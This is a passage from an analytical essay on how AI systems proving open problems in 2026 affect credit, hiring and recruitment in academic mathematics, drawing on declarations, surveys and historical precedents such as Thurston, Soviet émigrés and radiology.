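The outcome was better than Massot feared, at least at first. Avigad reports that by March, Math Inc had worked with the project's leaders to credit the team in its announcements and had promised to help revise the code, and that the community was "cautiously optimistic". The loss therefore seems negotiable when a company and a team of volunteers can talk directly, but it is less clear who would negotiate after a release of 722 papers.

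### Whose name goes on the proof

Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about who should get the credit for an AI proof. The most widely supported position is that credit and responsibility belong to humans "and should not be given to automated systems", as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration also asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to track down the earlier work that a machine's proof draws on. It grew out of a 2025 conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and 4,445 people had signed it by late November.

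OpenAI put only its own name on the unit distance paper. When a blogger singled out the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) compares this with the physics paper on the Higgs boson, which names a collaboration at the top and nearly 3,000 people at the end. A reader noted under the same post that Anthropic had just announced its own disproof, with Claude as the author.

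In August OpenAI defended its practice, arguing that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. It accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness. siliconreckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes one of the Declaration's authors, who called it clever and "extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. The post also notes that the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, accepts only identifiable human beings as authors.

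The dispute matters to premise 2 because each convention reduces the credit people receive. If the company or the model is the author, no individual can list the result on a CV. If the person who typed the prompt is the author, she can list it, but committees will soon learn to discount it. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, suspects that AI proofs will dilute the credit for human work whatever the rules, and can't see how the Declaration's recommendations would prevent it.

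People whose earlier ideas the AI used can lose credit too. In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The outside committee that checked the proof complained that it doesn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Baker makes a similar complaint about Navier–Stokes. Much of the news coverage never mentioned Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the programme that Buckmaster and Alpöge extended.

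Honest disclosure would help committees work out who did what, but researchers have a reason to avoid it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which participants trusted people who admitted using AI less than people who said nothing. In another experiment, only about a fifth of those who had written with a model mentioned it. Detection is unlikely to make up for missing disclosures, because a watermark is in the wording of a text and a mathematician can put a machine's theorem into her own words. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, urges journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure soon, while Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls covert use the outcome "to be avoided at all costs". Guo's rule subtracts whatever standard tools could have done, whether or not the author used them, so she gains nothing by hiding their use. She would still benefit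 from hiding the use of a stronger model that the committee doesn't have.

In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians post papers before journals review them, dealt with the volume more bluntly by limiting each submitter to two papers a month. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to post everything in OpenAI's October release. The cap makes it harder to win credit through quantity, but a submitter can still pass off a machine's proofs as her own in two papers a month.

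### Whether people can compete on other problems

This might matter less than it seems, because much of the value of credit is relative. A hiring committee with one post wants the best applicant, however many theorems that person has proved. Universities employ mathematicians largely because students take mathematics courses, as Baker and Avigad point out, so the number of posts needn't fall when AI starts proving theorems. The Fields Medal committee will still choose winners in 2030. If AI solves some of the problems, committees can rank people on the rest, and the total credit may not fall. Having an AI solve a problem first could even harm a mathematician less than having another person do so, because the AI doesn't compete for the same jobs.

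This is a good objection, but it holds only if there are still enough problems that people can win credit for solving, and if committees can tell who did what.

Baker still has dozens of problems in his notebooks that the public models couldn't solve in September, and he expects he can think of harder ones. But a field that is safe from AI now may not stay safe for the length of a doctorate. In May, Thomas Bloom of Manchester, who tracks solutions to Erdős's problems, said in *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (Physics World, 2026) that as far as he knew AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a notably abstract field. The autumn's proofs make that an unreliable basis for choosing a thesis topic.

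Rankings also become less reliable well before the problems run out. Suppose that a strong candidate averages four results in the period a committee reviews and a weaker one averages two, with the actual numbers varying by chance (each following a Poisson distribution). The strong candidate has more results 73% of the time. If AI takes three quarters of the problems, the averages fall to 1 and 0.5. The strong candidate is then ahead only 47% of the time, and the two are tied another 35% of the time. Someone still gets the job, but a student has less reason to think that talent and hard work will get it for her. Using AI could raise the numbers again, but Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that committees would then partly be rewarding whoever had the largest computing budget.

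Committees can better judge who did what if they are willing to spend the time. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) recommend hiring on talks, discussion and oral examination, not on papers alone. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Such tests show whether a person understands a proof, but not whether she found it. They also need an expert to judge them, whereas solving a prestigious problem used to impress even people who couldn't follow the proof.

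Even when both conditions hold, the objection applies only to competition within mathematics, where relative credit determines who gets ahead. A 22-year-old choosing between a doctorate and a job in finance is comparing mathematics with another career. If the best result she can hope for in mathematics has become less impressive, the doctorate is less attractive to her, even though the same is true for all her classmates.

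So the first half of premise 2 looks right for long projects on well-known problems, and for junior mathematicians whom committees must judge on a few papers. It is much less certain that total credit in mathematics has fallen. Even if it has, that alone would not be a reason to leave problems for people to solve. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

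AI also lets newcomers earn credit for solving problems. Liam Price, an American amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem about a generalisation of the prime numbers. Mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years without success, mostly using probability theory. The model took a different approach and proved the result in less than a page. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Price received public recognition for a result that few professionals could have hoped for.

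If thousands of people do what Price did, credit will spread more widely, and some of them may go on to learn the mathematics. But each amateur with a subscription might also give the doctoral student's conjecture to a model next month, which raises λ for her. Since Price supplied only the problem statement, a committee could learn almost nothing from the proof about whether he would notice if the next one were wrong.

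## Whether people can win recognition in other ways

Mathematicians who can no longer win much credit for solving problems might win it in at least two other ways, though Premise 2 assumes they can't. They could compete with one another and bar machines, as chess players do. Or they could honour work that the profession has long ranked below solving problems, such as explaining or checking a proof, asking a good question or building a theory.

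### Chess, Go and hand calculation

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people kept playing chess. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members at the end of 2022, although many seldom play, and much of the growth came from the pandemic and a Netflix series about a chess prodigy. The number of players with an international rating has also grown many times over, partly because the chess federation FIDE lowered the minimum rating.

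Chess's huge new audience hasn't made champions' prizes any larger. Kasparov and Nigel Short played for about £1.7 million in 1993, or roughly $2.5 million at the time. The 2024 championship match also had a prize fund of $2.5 million, which is less than half as much after inflation. The 1993 match had an unusually large prize fund, so this comparison doesn't prove that prizes have declined.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. He retired three years later, explaining that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He was 36 and past his best years, so AI may not have been his only reason. Other professionals stayed and got better. In a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared 5.8 million moves that professionals made between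 1950 and 2021 with the moves a Go program would have chosen. The quality of human moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier ones had been. Professionals had a strong reason to learn from the programs, because they had to play without them in tournaments.

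Contests that bar machines work in chess and Go because spectators enjoy watching people play, every game is new, and organisers can keep computers away from the players for a few hours. Research has none of these advantages. Hardly anyone would pay to watch a mathematician prove a lemma. Once an AI's proof is published, anyone can look it up. And nobody can keep a doctoral student away from AI for the two years she spends on a conjecture.

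A shorter contest with fresh problems could avoid the last two difficulties. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, the economics writer Noah Smith expects people to keep solving problems without AI as a hobby or sport, just as they still run sprints although cars are faster. School olympiads already work this way. But a weekend contest tests speed more than the patience that research takes, and few people could make a living from such contests.

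It would also leave out part of what mathematicians value. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that mathematics, like chess and Go, is a closed system with rules. Bessis thinks this description is badly wrong because mathematicians keep adding new concepts, whereas a chess player has no use for a new definition of the bishop.

Human computers are a less comforting precedent. Before electronic machines, observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed people called computers to calculate by hand. Employers wanted the numbers and didn't care how they got them, so the occupation vanished when machines supplied them more cheaply. Smith, whose great-uncle could multiply large numbers in his head, writes that people with this gift were once valuable employees and are now "just a curiosity".

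Some human computers moved on to running electronic computers. The six women who first programmed ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had all calculated by hand. Mathematicians have likewise moved on whenever computers took over part of their work. In a passage from 2014 that Understanding AI quotes, a writer predicted that if machines ever did what people now call research, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'" This works as long as people still have harder work to move on to.

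What happens to mathematicians therefore depends on whether the universities and governments that pay them want theorems or people who understand mathematics. A machine's proof can replace the mathematician only in the first case, which is the position human computers were in.

### Whether solving was ever the point

In September, a week after the Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Like Bessis, they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Other mathematicians used to discuss and simplify the ideas behind a solution until a student could learn them from a textbook. When companies solve problems in bulk and rush to announce them, that slow work may never happen. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

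If the medallists are right, the profession could reward understanding directly instead of the proxy. But people tend to use a proxy because the real thing is hard to measure, and the medallists don't suggest how to measure understanding. The postdoc M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), agrees that mathematics is about understanding and calls the declaration a wasted chance to change what institutions reward. Departments count papers and citations, and Doğan finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it well.

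Some mathematicians see solving problems as a goal in itself rather than a proxy. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to people who want above all to understand, and value problems as a means to that. He worries that the declaration implies that many mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament. Jacob Tsimerman, who didn't sign either, has written that many people mainly enjoy the solving, and that if it disappears they "might not want to do it anymore".

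The profession could therefore give as much recognition as before and still lose these people. It is less clear whether losing them would harm oversight. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues expected no great exodus if AI solved every concrete problem, "just a different crowd". People drawn to explaining and checking might oversee AI better than people drawn to being first.

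Mathematicians might also be harder to attract at a young age. When Gowers was about 11, he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unproved, and tried to prove it. He took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences of those, and found that the third set of differences was always 6. More generally, he found that taking differences n times turns the nth powers into a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers up to n). This got him nowhere near a proof, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them far better than he would have otherwise. An 11-year-old seems less likely to be drawn in by the task of explaining a machine's proof.

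Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, objects that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and use theorems they have never fully understood. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen also points out that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge with large rewards, and that nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

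He is probably right that mathematicians will come to rely on machine proofs they only partly understand. But his example counts against the hope of replacing lost credit, because satellite navigation made longitude easy to find and ended the rewards for finding it. His view that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces gives that hope more support.

Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, doubts that the profession has served understanding any better than the companies have. The medallists write that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) replies with a list of people the profession failed. Karen Uhlenbeck, who later became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, heard that "people did not hire women" when she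 looked for a permanent job after her doctorate in 1968. Berkeley kept Julia Robinson, known for her work on Hilbert's tenth problem, from teaching mathematics for 35 years and agreed to appoint her only after her election to the National Academy of Sciences.

This history is a reason for caution about new ways of giving credit. Bessis criticizes rewarding only theorems, but he concedes that the rule reduced arbitrariness and nepotism, since a proof is valid whoever wrote it. Uhlenbeck's and Robinson's careers show that the rule still gave little protection. A committee that hires for "understanding" or "taste" would have even more room to prefer people who resemble its members.

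### Proposals to reward other work

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss what the profession should do. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they want it to stop placing "primary value on the first demonstration of a result", particularly when AI tools can find the argument with little work. Hiring and promotion committees would also credit people for:

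- turning a significant machine proof into readable mathematics
- building and maintaining formal libraries
- posing new questions and conjectures, and opening new directions
- proving something independently, or making real partial progress, even if an AI's work overlaps with it.

The last item would help a doctoral student if an AI settles her conjecture when she is halfway through her work. Job applicants might submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics. The group also recommends that a paper using a result cite whichever account of it will help readers most. That could move a lot of credit from whoever proved a theorem first to whoever explained it best.

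Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, thinks the profession shouldn't wait for a consensus. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) asks departments to use this year's job advertisements to list the activities they value. He compares the current system to a prisoner's dilemma. If only the first solution to a problem counts, the best strategy is to solve as many problems as possible with AI and write up each solution as badly as journals allow. Once some people do this, everyone else has to do the same or fall behind.

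Harlev felt this pressure after using AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory. He and his adviser spent three weeks refining the proof until its key ideas were clear, and he grew anxious that somebody else would publish first. Suppose that finding and checking such a proof takes a week. Someone who skips the refining can finish four papers in the time a careful author takes to finish one, so a clear paper has to earn four times the credit of an unrefined one to be worth writing. If AI cuts the finding and checking to one working day, a clear paper has to earn 16 times as much. Committees therefore need to give more extra credit for explaining theorems as AI gets faster at proving them.

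A single department can start giving that credit, and it may hire good people whom other departments overlook. But a student who plans to apply to 50 departments will still work toward what the other 49 reward.

Journals could also demand evidence that authors understand their papers. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, restates the traditional norm that authors should understand the argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. One respondent to the survey of young researchers suggested that journals reject any paper whose authors can't supply a video lecture explaining it.

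### Whether committees could judge the work

Readers can judge an explanation by whether it helped them. A live explanation is better evidence, because the audience can ask questions that the speaker didn't prepare for. But a department that gave each of 300 applicants an hour with three examiners would need 900 hours of examiners' time. In practice it would examine only a shortlist, probably still chosen by looking at papers, so the applicants whom the new criteria are meant to help might never be examined.

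Checking is harder to reward because someone who reads a proof carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to show for it. Work on a formal library at least leaves a public record that other contributors have reviewed. For other kinds of checking, a committee could give applicants a proof with planted errors and see which ones they find.

Questions and theories are the hardest contributions to judge in time for a hiring decision. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, describes deciding which mathematics is interesting as a final stronghold for people. But it may take ten years to find out whether a new question was good, and a postdoc has about three. Theorems used to provide the early evidence. Without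 them, committees may rely on who recommends the applicant. That would strengthen the Matthew effect, because a famous adviser's opinion of a question counts for more than an unknown adviser's.

### Whether AI could do it too

Mathematicians have started to call the work between checking a proof and understanding it "digestion". In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu explains why digestion should be harder to automate than proving or checking. A proof is either right or wrong, which gives an AI system a clear target, but no comparable test shows whether a community has understood it. Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced".

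People already use AI for some of this work, though. One young researcher told Brandenberger and colleagues that it had made reading papers much faster, because most questions no longer had to wait for an adviser. People may have to use AI to explain the largest machine proofs. As Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in four pages. Reading the Lean code behind it at 10,000 lines a day would take more than four and a half years. Whoever explains that proof will almost certainly have an AI condense it first, and a committee that followed Guo's rule would then subtract the AI's share of the explanation.

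In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that the ability to explain and defend a proof could still distinguish people from AI, though they expected that later systems might pass that test too. They noted that people considered playing chess well a good measure of intelligence until machines could do it. They also judged that a fully autonomous AI could not yet settle deep conjectures. About two months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

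An oral examination remains useful even if AI can explain everything better than people can, because its purpose is to find out what a particular person understands. Examiners can keep machines out of the room for an hour, as chess organisers do. Oral examinations are therefore the only chess-style contest between people that works well in research. They can provide the test of ability that theorems no longer provide because of AI, although passing one is unlikely to make anyone famous.

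Posing questions is a less secure way to win recognition. Etingof and Gerovitch expect society to need mathematicians to formulate and rank questions, but accept that AI may eventually do this better too. Braverman's appeal to what mathematicians want doesn't depend on their outperforming AI, because a community can decide what it cares about regardless of what AI can do. But people earn a reputation for choosing well only if others find it hard to do the same, so this may preserve a role for mathematicians without earning them much credit.

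### Who would pay for understanding

Smith is optimistic that mathematicians will still be paid because they cost so little. He puts the combined salaries of academic mathematicians in the United States at $4–5 billion a year at most, about what Americans spend on Halloween candy. He thinks a country that AI has made richer will happily employ them as "professional math-understanders".

The mathematician Benjamin Collas is less confident that anyone will. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that understanding was always the real product of mathematics, but that no one ever worked out how to pay for it. Grants pay for theorems, and universities justify the rest by teaching. It can take years to turn a correct proof into something others can build on, and OpenAI provided no money for that work when it announced its ten results in August.

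Smith and Collas could both be right, since a service can be cheap and still have no buyer. Etingof and Gerovitch point to existing sources of money, including teaching, which remains in demand, and endowments that universities can generally spend only on mathematics. These mostly protect permanent posts. Junior researchers depend more on grants, and one of them feared how an administrator would choose between AI credits for a professor and a postdoctoral grant costing 20 times as much. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, wants mathematicians to redefine their job around human understanding and to explain the new definition to governments and the public. Otherwise, officials may go on thinking they are paying for theorems.

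AI companies are another possible source of recognition. Collas reports that training models on published papers and online forums gave disappointing results, so companies commissioned new explanations from mathematicians. This work is paid, but it brings little public recognition when the explanations are mainly used to train models. Demand may also shrink as models learn to write them.

Young researchers have their own doubts about a career in digestion. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether they would still want to be mathematicians if their main creative task became talks, surveys, textbooks and conversations about existing proofs. In the comments, one suspected that the idea came mostly from people with tenure, and found it hard to imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale. Another didn't think the job would be very pleasant. A third objected to the word "digestion" as a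 term borrowed from AI companies.

Other commenters were more hopeful. One was relieved that the pressure to publish might ease, and another said they had never cared much about pushing the frontier forward, adding "I just wanted to know". Because these people chose to comment, their responses show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

One respondent found it "quite insulting" that several professors had handed them AI-generated proofs to check, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Checking an AI's output is a large part of overseeing it. Mathematicians have long looked down on such work, and Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, a leading number theorist of the early twentieth century, who called exposition and criticism "work for second-rate minds". New hiring rules can get people paid to check and explain, but their colleagues may take longer to admire them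 for it.

Smith thinks people can manage without that sort of admiration. He writes that some of the excitement of becoming a mathematician must have come from the dream of doing what nobody else could, but that truck drivers and financial advisers live without it. A reader disagreed in a comment, arguing that people need to be known for something and that a skill stops earning respect once anyone can do it with a phone. The reader's father had been the local authority on identifying birds, which an app can now do, and near the end of his life strangers at a nature reserve came over to ask, reverently, whether it was really him.

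That limits what new rules about credit can achieve, since an explanation that anyone could get from an AI won't impress people for long. Even so, the second half of premise 2 looks weaker than the first. Mathematicians can recognise understanding when they examine it in person, and universities already pay many of them to teach it. The gap is most likely to remain between the doctorate and a permanent post, where money is least secure and a committee may reject candidates without interviewing them. A student who starts a doctorate now will reach that stage in about five years, and she has to choose what to get good at before she knows which of these proposals will be adopted.

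## Whether fewer people train as experts

Premise 3, that fewer capable people complete expert training, is partly a prediction about what students and postdocs will decide. They can leave mathematics long before anyone changes the hiring rules. The best evidence of their intentions is the survey of young mathematicians by Brandenberger and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT.

They first surveyed only their own department, then opened a longer questionnaire to others from 17 September to 8 October 2026. Colleagues passed it on through departmental mailing lists and conference group chats. It drew 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, mainly in pure mathematics. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics after their current stage, 69.9%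 said it had become less likely over the past couple of months.

The paper shows most of its other results in charts. The table also includes figures from those charts, as reported in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

| Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
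| Staying in academic mathematics | less likely, 69.9% | more likely, 9% |
| Motivation to do research | lower, 77% | higher, 10% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | harder, 76.3% | easier, 6.9% |
| Using AI for research (those who do) | dislike it, 54.8% | like it, 31% |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | unhappy, 76.5% | – |

According to Radar Digital, 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only about 8%, or roughly 20 people, had decided to.

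The 69.9% figure also does not measure how much less likely these people are to stay. If each of them became 5 percentage points less likely to stay, and each of the 9% became 5 points more likely, about three fewer out of every 100 respondents would stay. If the changes were 40 points, about 24 fewer would stay.

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey was not rigorous. Worried people were probably more likely to respond, and nobody knows how many saw the questionnaire and ignored it. Almost all the answers came before OpenAI's October release, and all came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so attitudes may have changed since.

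The question about staying didn't mention AI either. It followed one that did, so most people probably had AI in mind, but American students had other reasons to worry. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) describes young researchers across the sciences turning away from academic careers as policy on funding and international students changed.

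The survey is also an imperfect test of premise 3 because it asked about academic careers. Someone who finishes a doctorate and then leaves academia has still completed most of an expert's training, and may be quite capable of checking an AI's work in a company. Since all the respondents were already in training, their answers can't show whether undergraduates are being put off starting.

### Credit, jobs and enjoyment

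Respondents gave at least three reasons for leaving in their written comments. The first was lost credit. One person had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had found. They thought the papers looked good on a CV, but added "I am not proud of them". Another had seen collaborators lose papers to AI results, and now found it hard to commit to any project. A third was disappointed that there were many problems they would never be the first to solve.

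Other comments were about jobs and grants. One respondent feared that universities would use AI to justify hiring fewer tenure-track staff. Nearly 70% worried that money for basic mathematics would move to private AI laboratories, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). This worry has some basis, since Understanding AI mentions a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions, with AI in mathematics as a case study. In October the Simons Foundation, together with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $15 million in support for mathematics, but DeepTech quotes a commenter on Tao's blog who reckoned that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs. One respondent, however, thought it equally plausible that AI would raise the demand for mathematicians, because more of them would be needed to keep up with it.

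A third group of comments was about the work itself. One respondent didn't enjoy what they called the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave, even if they could compete with colleagues who used it. Another had solved several research questions with AI and was excited to see the answers, but missed the fun of struggling with a problem. According to DeepTech, more than half of the respondents would not want to spend their careers mainly digesting proofs.

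Fear of what AI might do to everyone was a further reason for a few people. One was considering a move into AI safety. Another wrote that they were less worried about whether mathematics would be rewarding in ten years than about whether there would be people to do it.

These reasons are hard to separate even within one person. A respondent asked how committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers", which is a worry about both credit and jobs. If the doctoral student with the conjecture loses her result to an AI, she might leave because she has nothing to show a committee or because the loss has made the work less enjoyable, and she would give the same survey answer in either case.

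The totals don't show whether concern about jobs or concern about credit is making people less likely to stay. If 69.9% became less likely to stay and 76.3% expect a harder search for a tenure-track job, at least 46% must have given both answers, or about two thirds of those who became less likely to stay. The same arithmetic works for the 76.5% who would be unhappy if an AI solved their problem, so the overlap doesn't single out jobs as the cause. It would help to know whether people who feel secure about jobs but not about credit are also thinking of leaving. The answers are in the raw data, which Brandenberger and colleagues deliberately published with very little analysis.

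### The field that Thurston emptied

Mathematicians have lost problems to an overwhelming competitor before, and how they responded is better evidence than what students expect to do. In the study of foliations, the competitor was William Thurston, whose early theorems included one giving the exact conditions under which a space admits a foliation. Thurston (1994) recalls in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that people began to leave the field within a couple of years. Mathematicians advised one another to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

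Thurston partly blamed his own papers, which assumed so much background that newcomers found them very hard to learn from. He also thought he had left too little for others to gain, since in a "credit-driven system" they needed what he called theorem-credits as well as understanding. He didn't think the field had run out of good questions.

He worked differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He wrote notes for a graduate course and sent new instalments every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He concentrated on explaining his way of thinking, and was slow to state or publish all the theorems he could prove. This left room for others to find their own proofs and get credit for them, and the field was still thriving when he wrote the essay.

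The exodus from foliations is the closest precedent for the argument from credit, since nobody in the field lost a salary to Thurston. But the evidence is his own recollection some two decades later, which can't show how much of the exodus came from lost credit and how much from unreadable papers. AI proofs can cause both problems. The field also didn't die altogether. Thurston says a few people stayed and parts of the theory did well, and *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) describes recent work by G. Meigniez that returned to Thurston's ideas and obtained unexpected results.

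The most important difference is that people who left foliations could go to another part of mathematics. Thurston was one man, and he could drive people out of only the field he was working in. OpenAI's October release covered hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Thurston also had a secure enough reputation that he felt little need to compete for more credit, so he gave up little by holding back theorems. A company that uses theorems to show investors how good its model is would give up much more by doing the same.

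### Soviet mathematicians in America

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. After decades of partial isolation, they were very strong in some fields, such as differential equations, and weaker in others. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran measured the effect of the new competition by comparing Americans whose research overlapped heavily with the Soviet specialities to those whose research did not.

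The Americans who faced the most competition became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper that became a major success. In a later paper, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that Americans tended to leave the fields that received the most newcomers rather than move into them to learn from the arrivals.

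This is much firmer evidence than Thurston's memoir, because the timing had nothing to do with the state of any particular field in America. As with AI, strong competitors arrived suddenly and were better in some areas than in others. But the newcomers competed for posts and journal space as well as for theorems, so the study can't separate the effects of lost credit from those of lost jobs. An AI system doesn't apply for a post, although an administrator may fund AI instead of a post. The people in the study had also mostly finished their training, so it is weaker evidence about whether students were put off.

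AI is a more worrying case for oversight than the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians. Borjas and Doran found that the Soviet mathematicians' papers made up for the ones the Americans no longer wrote. The newcomers were experts themselves, so the country ended up with at least as many people who could check a proof as before. When AI makes up for lost papers, it doesn't add any people who can check proofs.

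### Radiologists and a prediction that failed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Gong and colleagues (2019) surveyed 322 medical students in Canada and found that about two thirds expected AI to reduce the demand for radiologists. One in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because of anxiety about AI. Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 medical students in Britain, and 49% said AI made them less likely to choose the field.

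The expected shortage of recruits didn't occur. Competition for training places in Britain increased in the years after the survey. American programmes offered a record of just over 1,200 radiology residencies in 2025, and radiologists were among the country's best-paid doctors. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing.

So recruitment can stay healthy for several years after a survey in which half of the respondents feel less drawn to a career, which is a good reason not to read the 69.9% as a forecast. But radiology differs from mathematics in two ways. Radiologists kept their jobs because AI did not replace them, whereas AI has already proved the theorems that mathematicians hoped to prove. Credit for discovery also matters little in radiology, because a hospital pays for a correct reading of a scan and the patient doesn't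 care whether someone else could have read it first. The case therefore suggests that fear of losing a job does little lasting damage to recruitment as long as the jobs are there. It doesn't show how recruitment would change if people kept their jobs but no longer got credit for discoveries.

### Fewer places or fewer applicants

Enrolment figures record what people did, but they depend on universities' decisions as much as on students'. Doctoral admissions at 55 research universities fell by 15% for autumn 2026, according to the Association of American Universities. Applications from American students rose by 3%, so the fall in admissions is hard to attribute to Americans losing interest in research. Applications from abroad fell by 21%.

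It had also started earlier. New doctoral enrolment in the sciences fell by 10% in 2025, mostly among international students, according to a New York Times story summarised in MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026).

Computing shows the same gap between places and applicants. In departments that reported figures for both years, the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8%, from 3,419 in 2024 to 2,982 in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Yet in a group of departments that the association followed from 2022 to 2025, applications from Americans rose by 44% and those from abroad by 88%. The rise may only reflect anxious students applying to more places. Still, there was no sign of a shortage of people who wanted to do research in computing, even as AI rapidly got better at writing code.

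The number of doctorates awarded in computing rose by 14.4% in 2025 because the large intakes of the early 2020s were finishing. The smaller intake of 2025 will mostly finish around 2030, so the drop in new students won't show up in the number of doctorates for several years.

None of these figures can show the effect of AI solving prestige problems. Most people who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 applied the previous winter, before the unit distance result in May. Those applying now, for autumn 2027, are the first applicants to know about the events of 2026.

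In November Dartmouth College announced that its mathematics department, which normally takes seven to nine doctoral students a year, would admit none for 2027–28. The Chinese news outlet 封面新闻 reports in *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026) that the deadline was 15 December and that the college will not read the applications it has already received. The official reason is a review of the department. D’Agostino notes in *It Is a Small Math Program* (2026) that the college is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending.

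An anonymous Dartmouth mathematics professor gave several reasons, starting with falling federal support for theoretical research and a change in the administration's priorities. He also thought AI had weakened the case for training people to find proofs on their own, and that administrators now wanted to know why they should keep paying for it. He estimated that one doctorate costs $500,000 or more over five years, so a normal year's intake costs roughly $4 million. George Washington University had paused five doctoral programmes earlier in the year, including mathematics, but for financial reasons. Its mathematics department plans to offer funded places again for autumn 2027.

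If AI did contribute to Dartmouth's decision, it did so without any student deciding that mathematics had become less rewarding. This mechanism differs from the one in premise 3 and may be faster, because an administrator can remove eight places in a single decision without waiting for individual students to change their preferences.

### Who is likely to go

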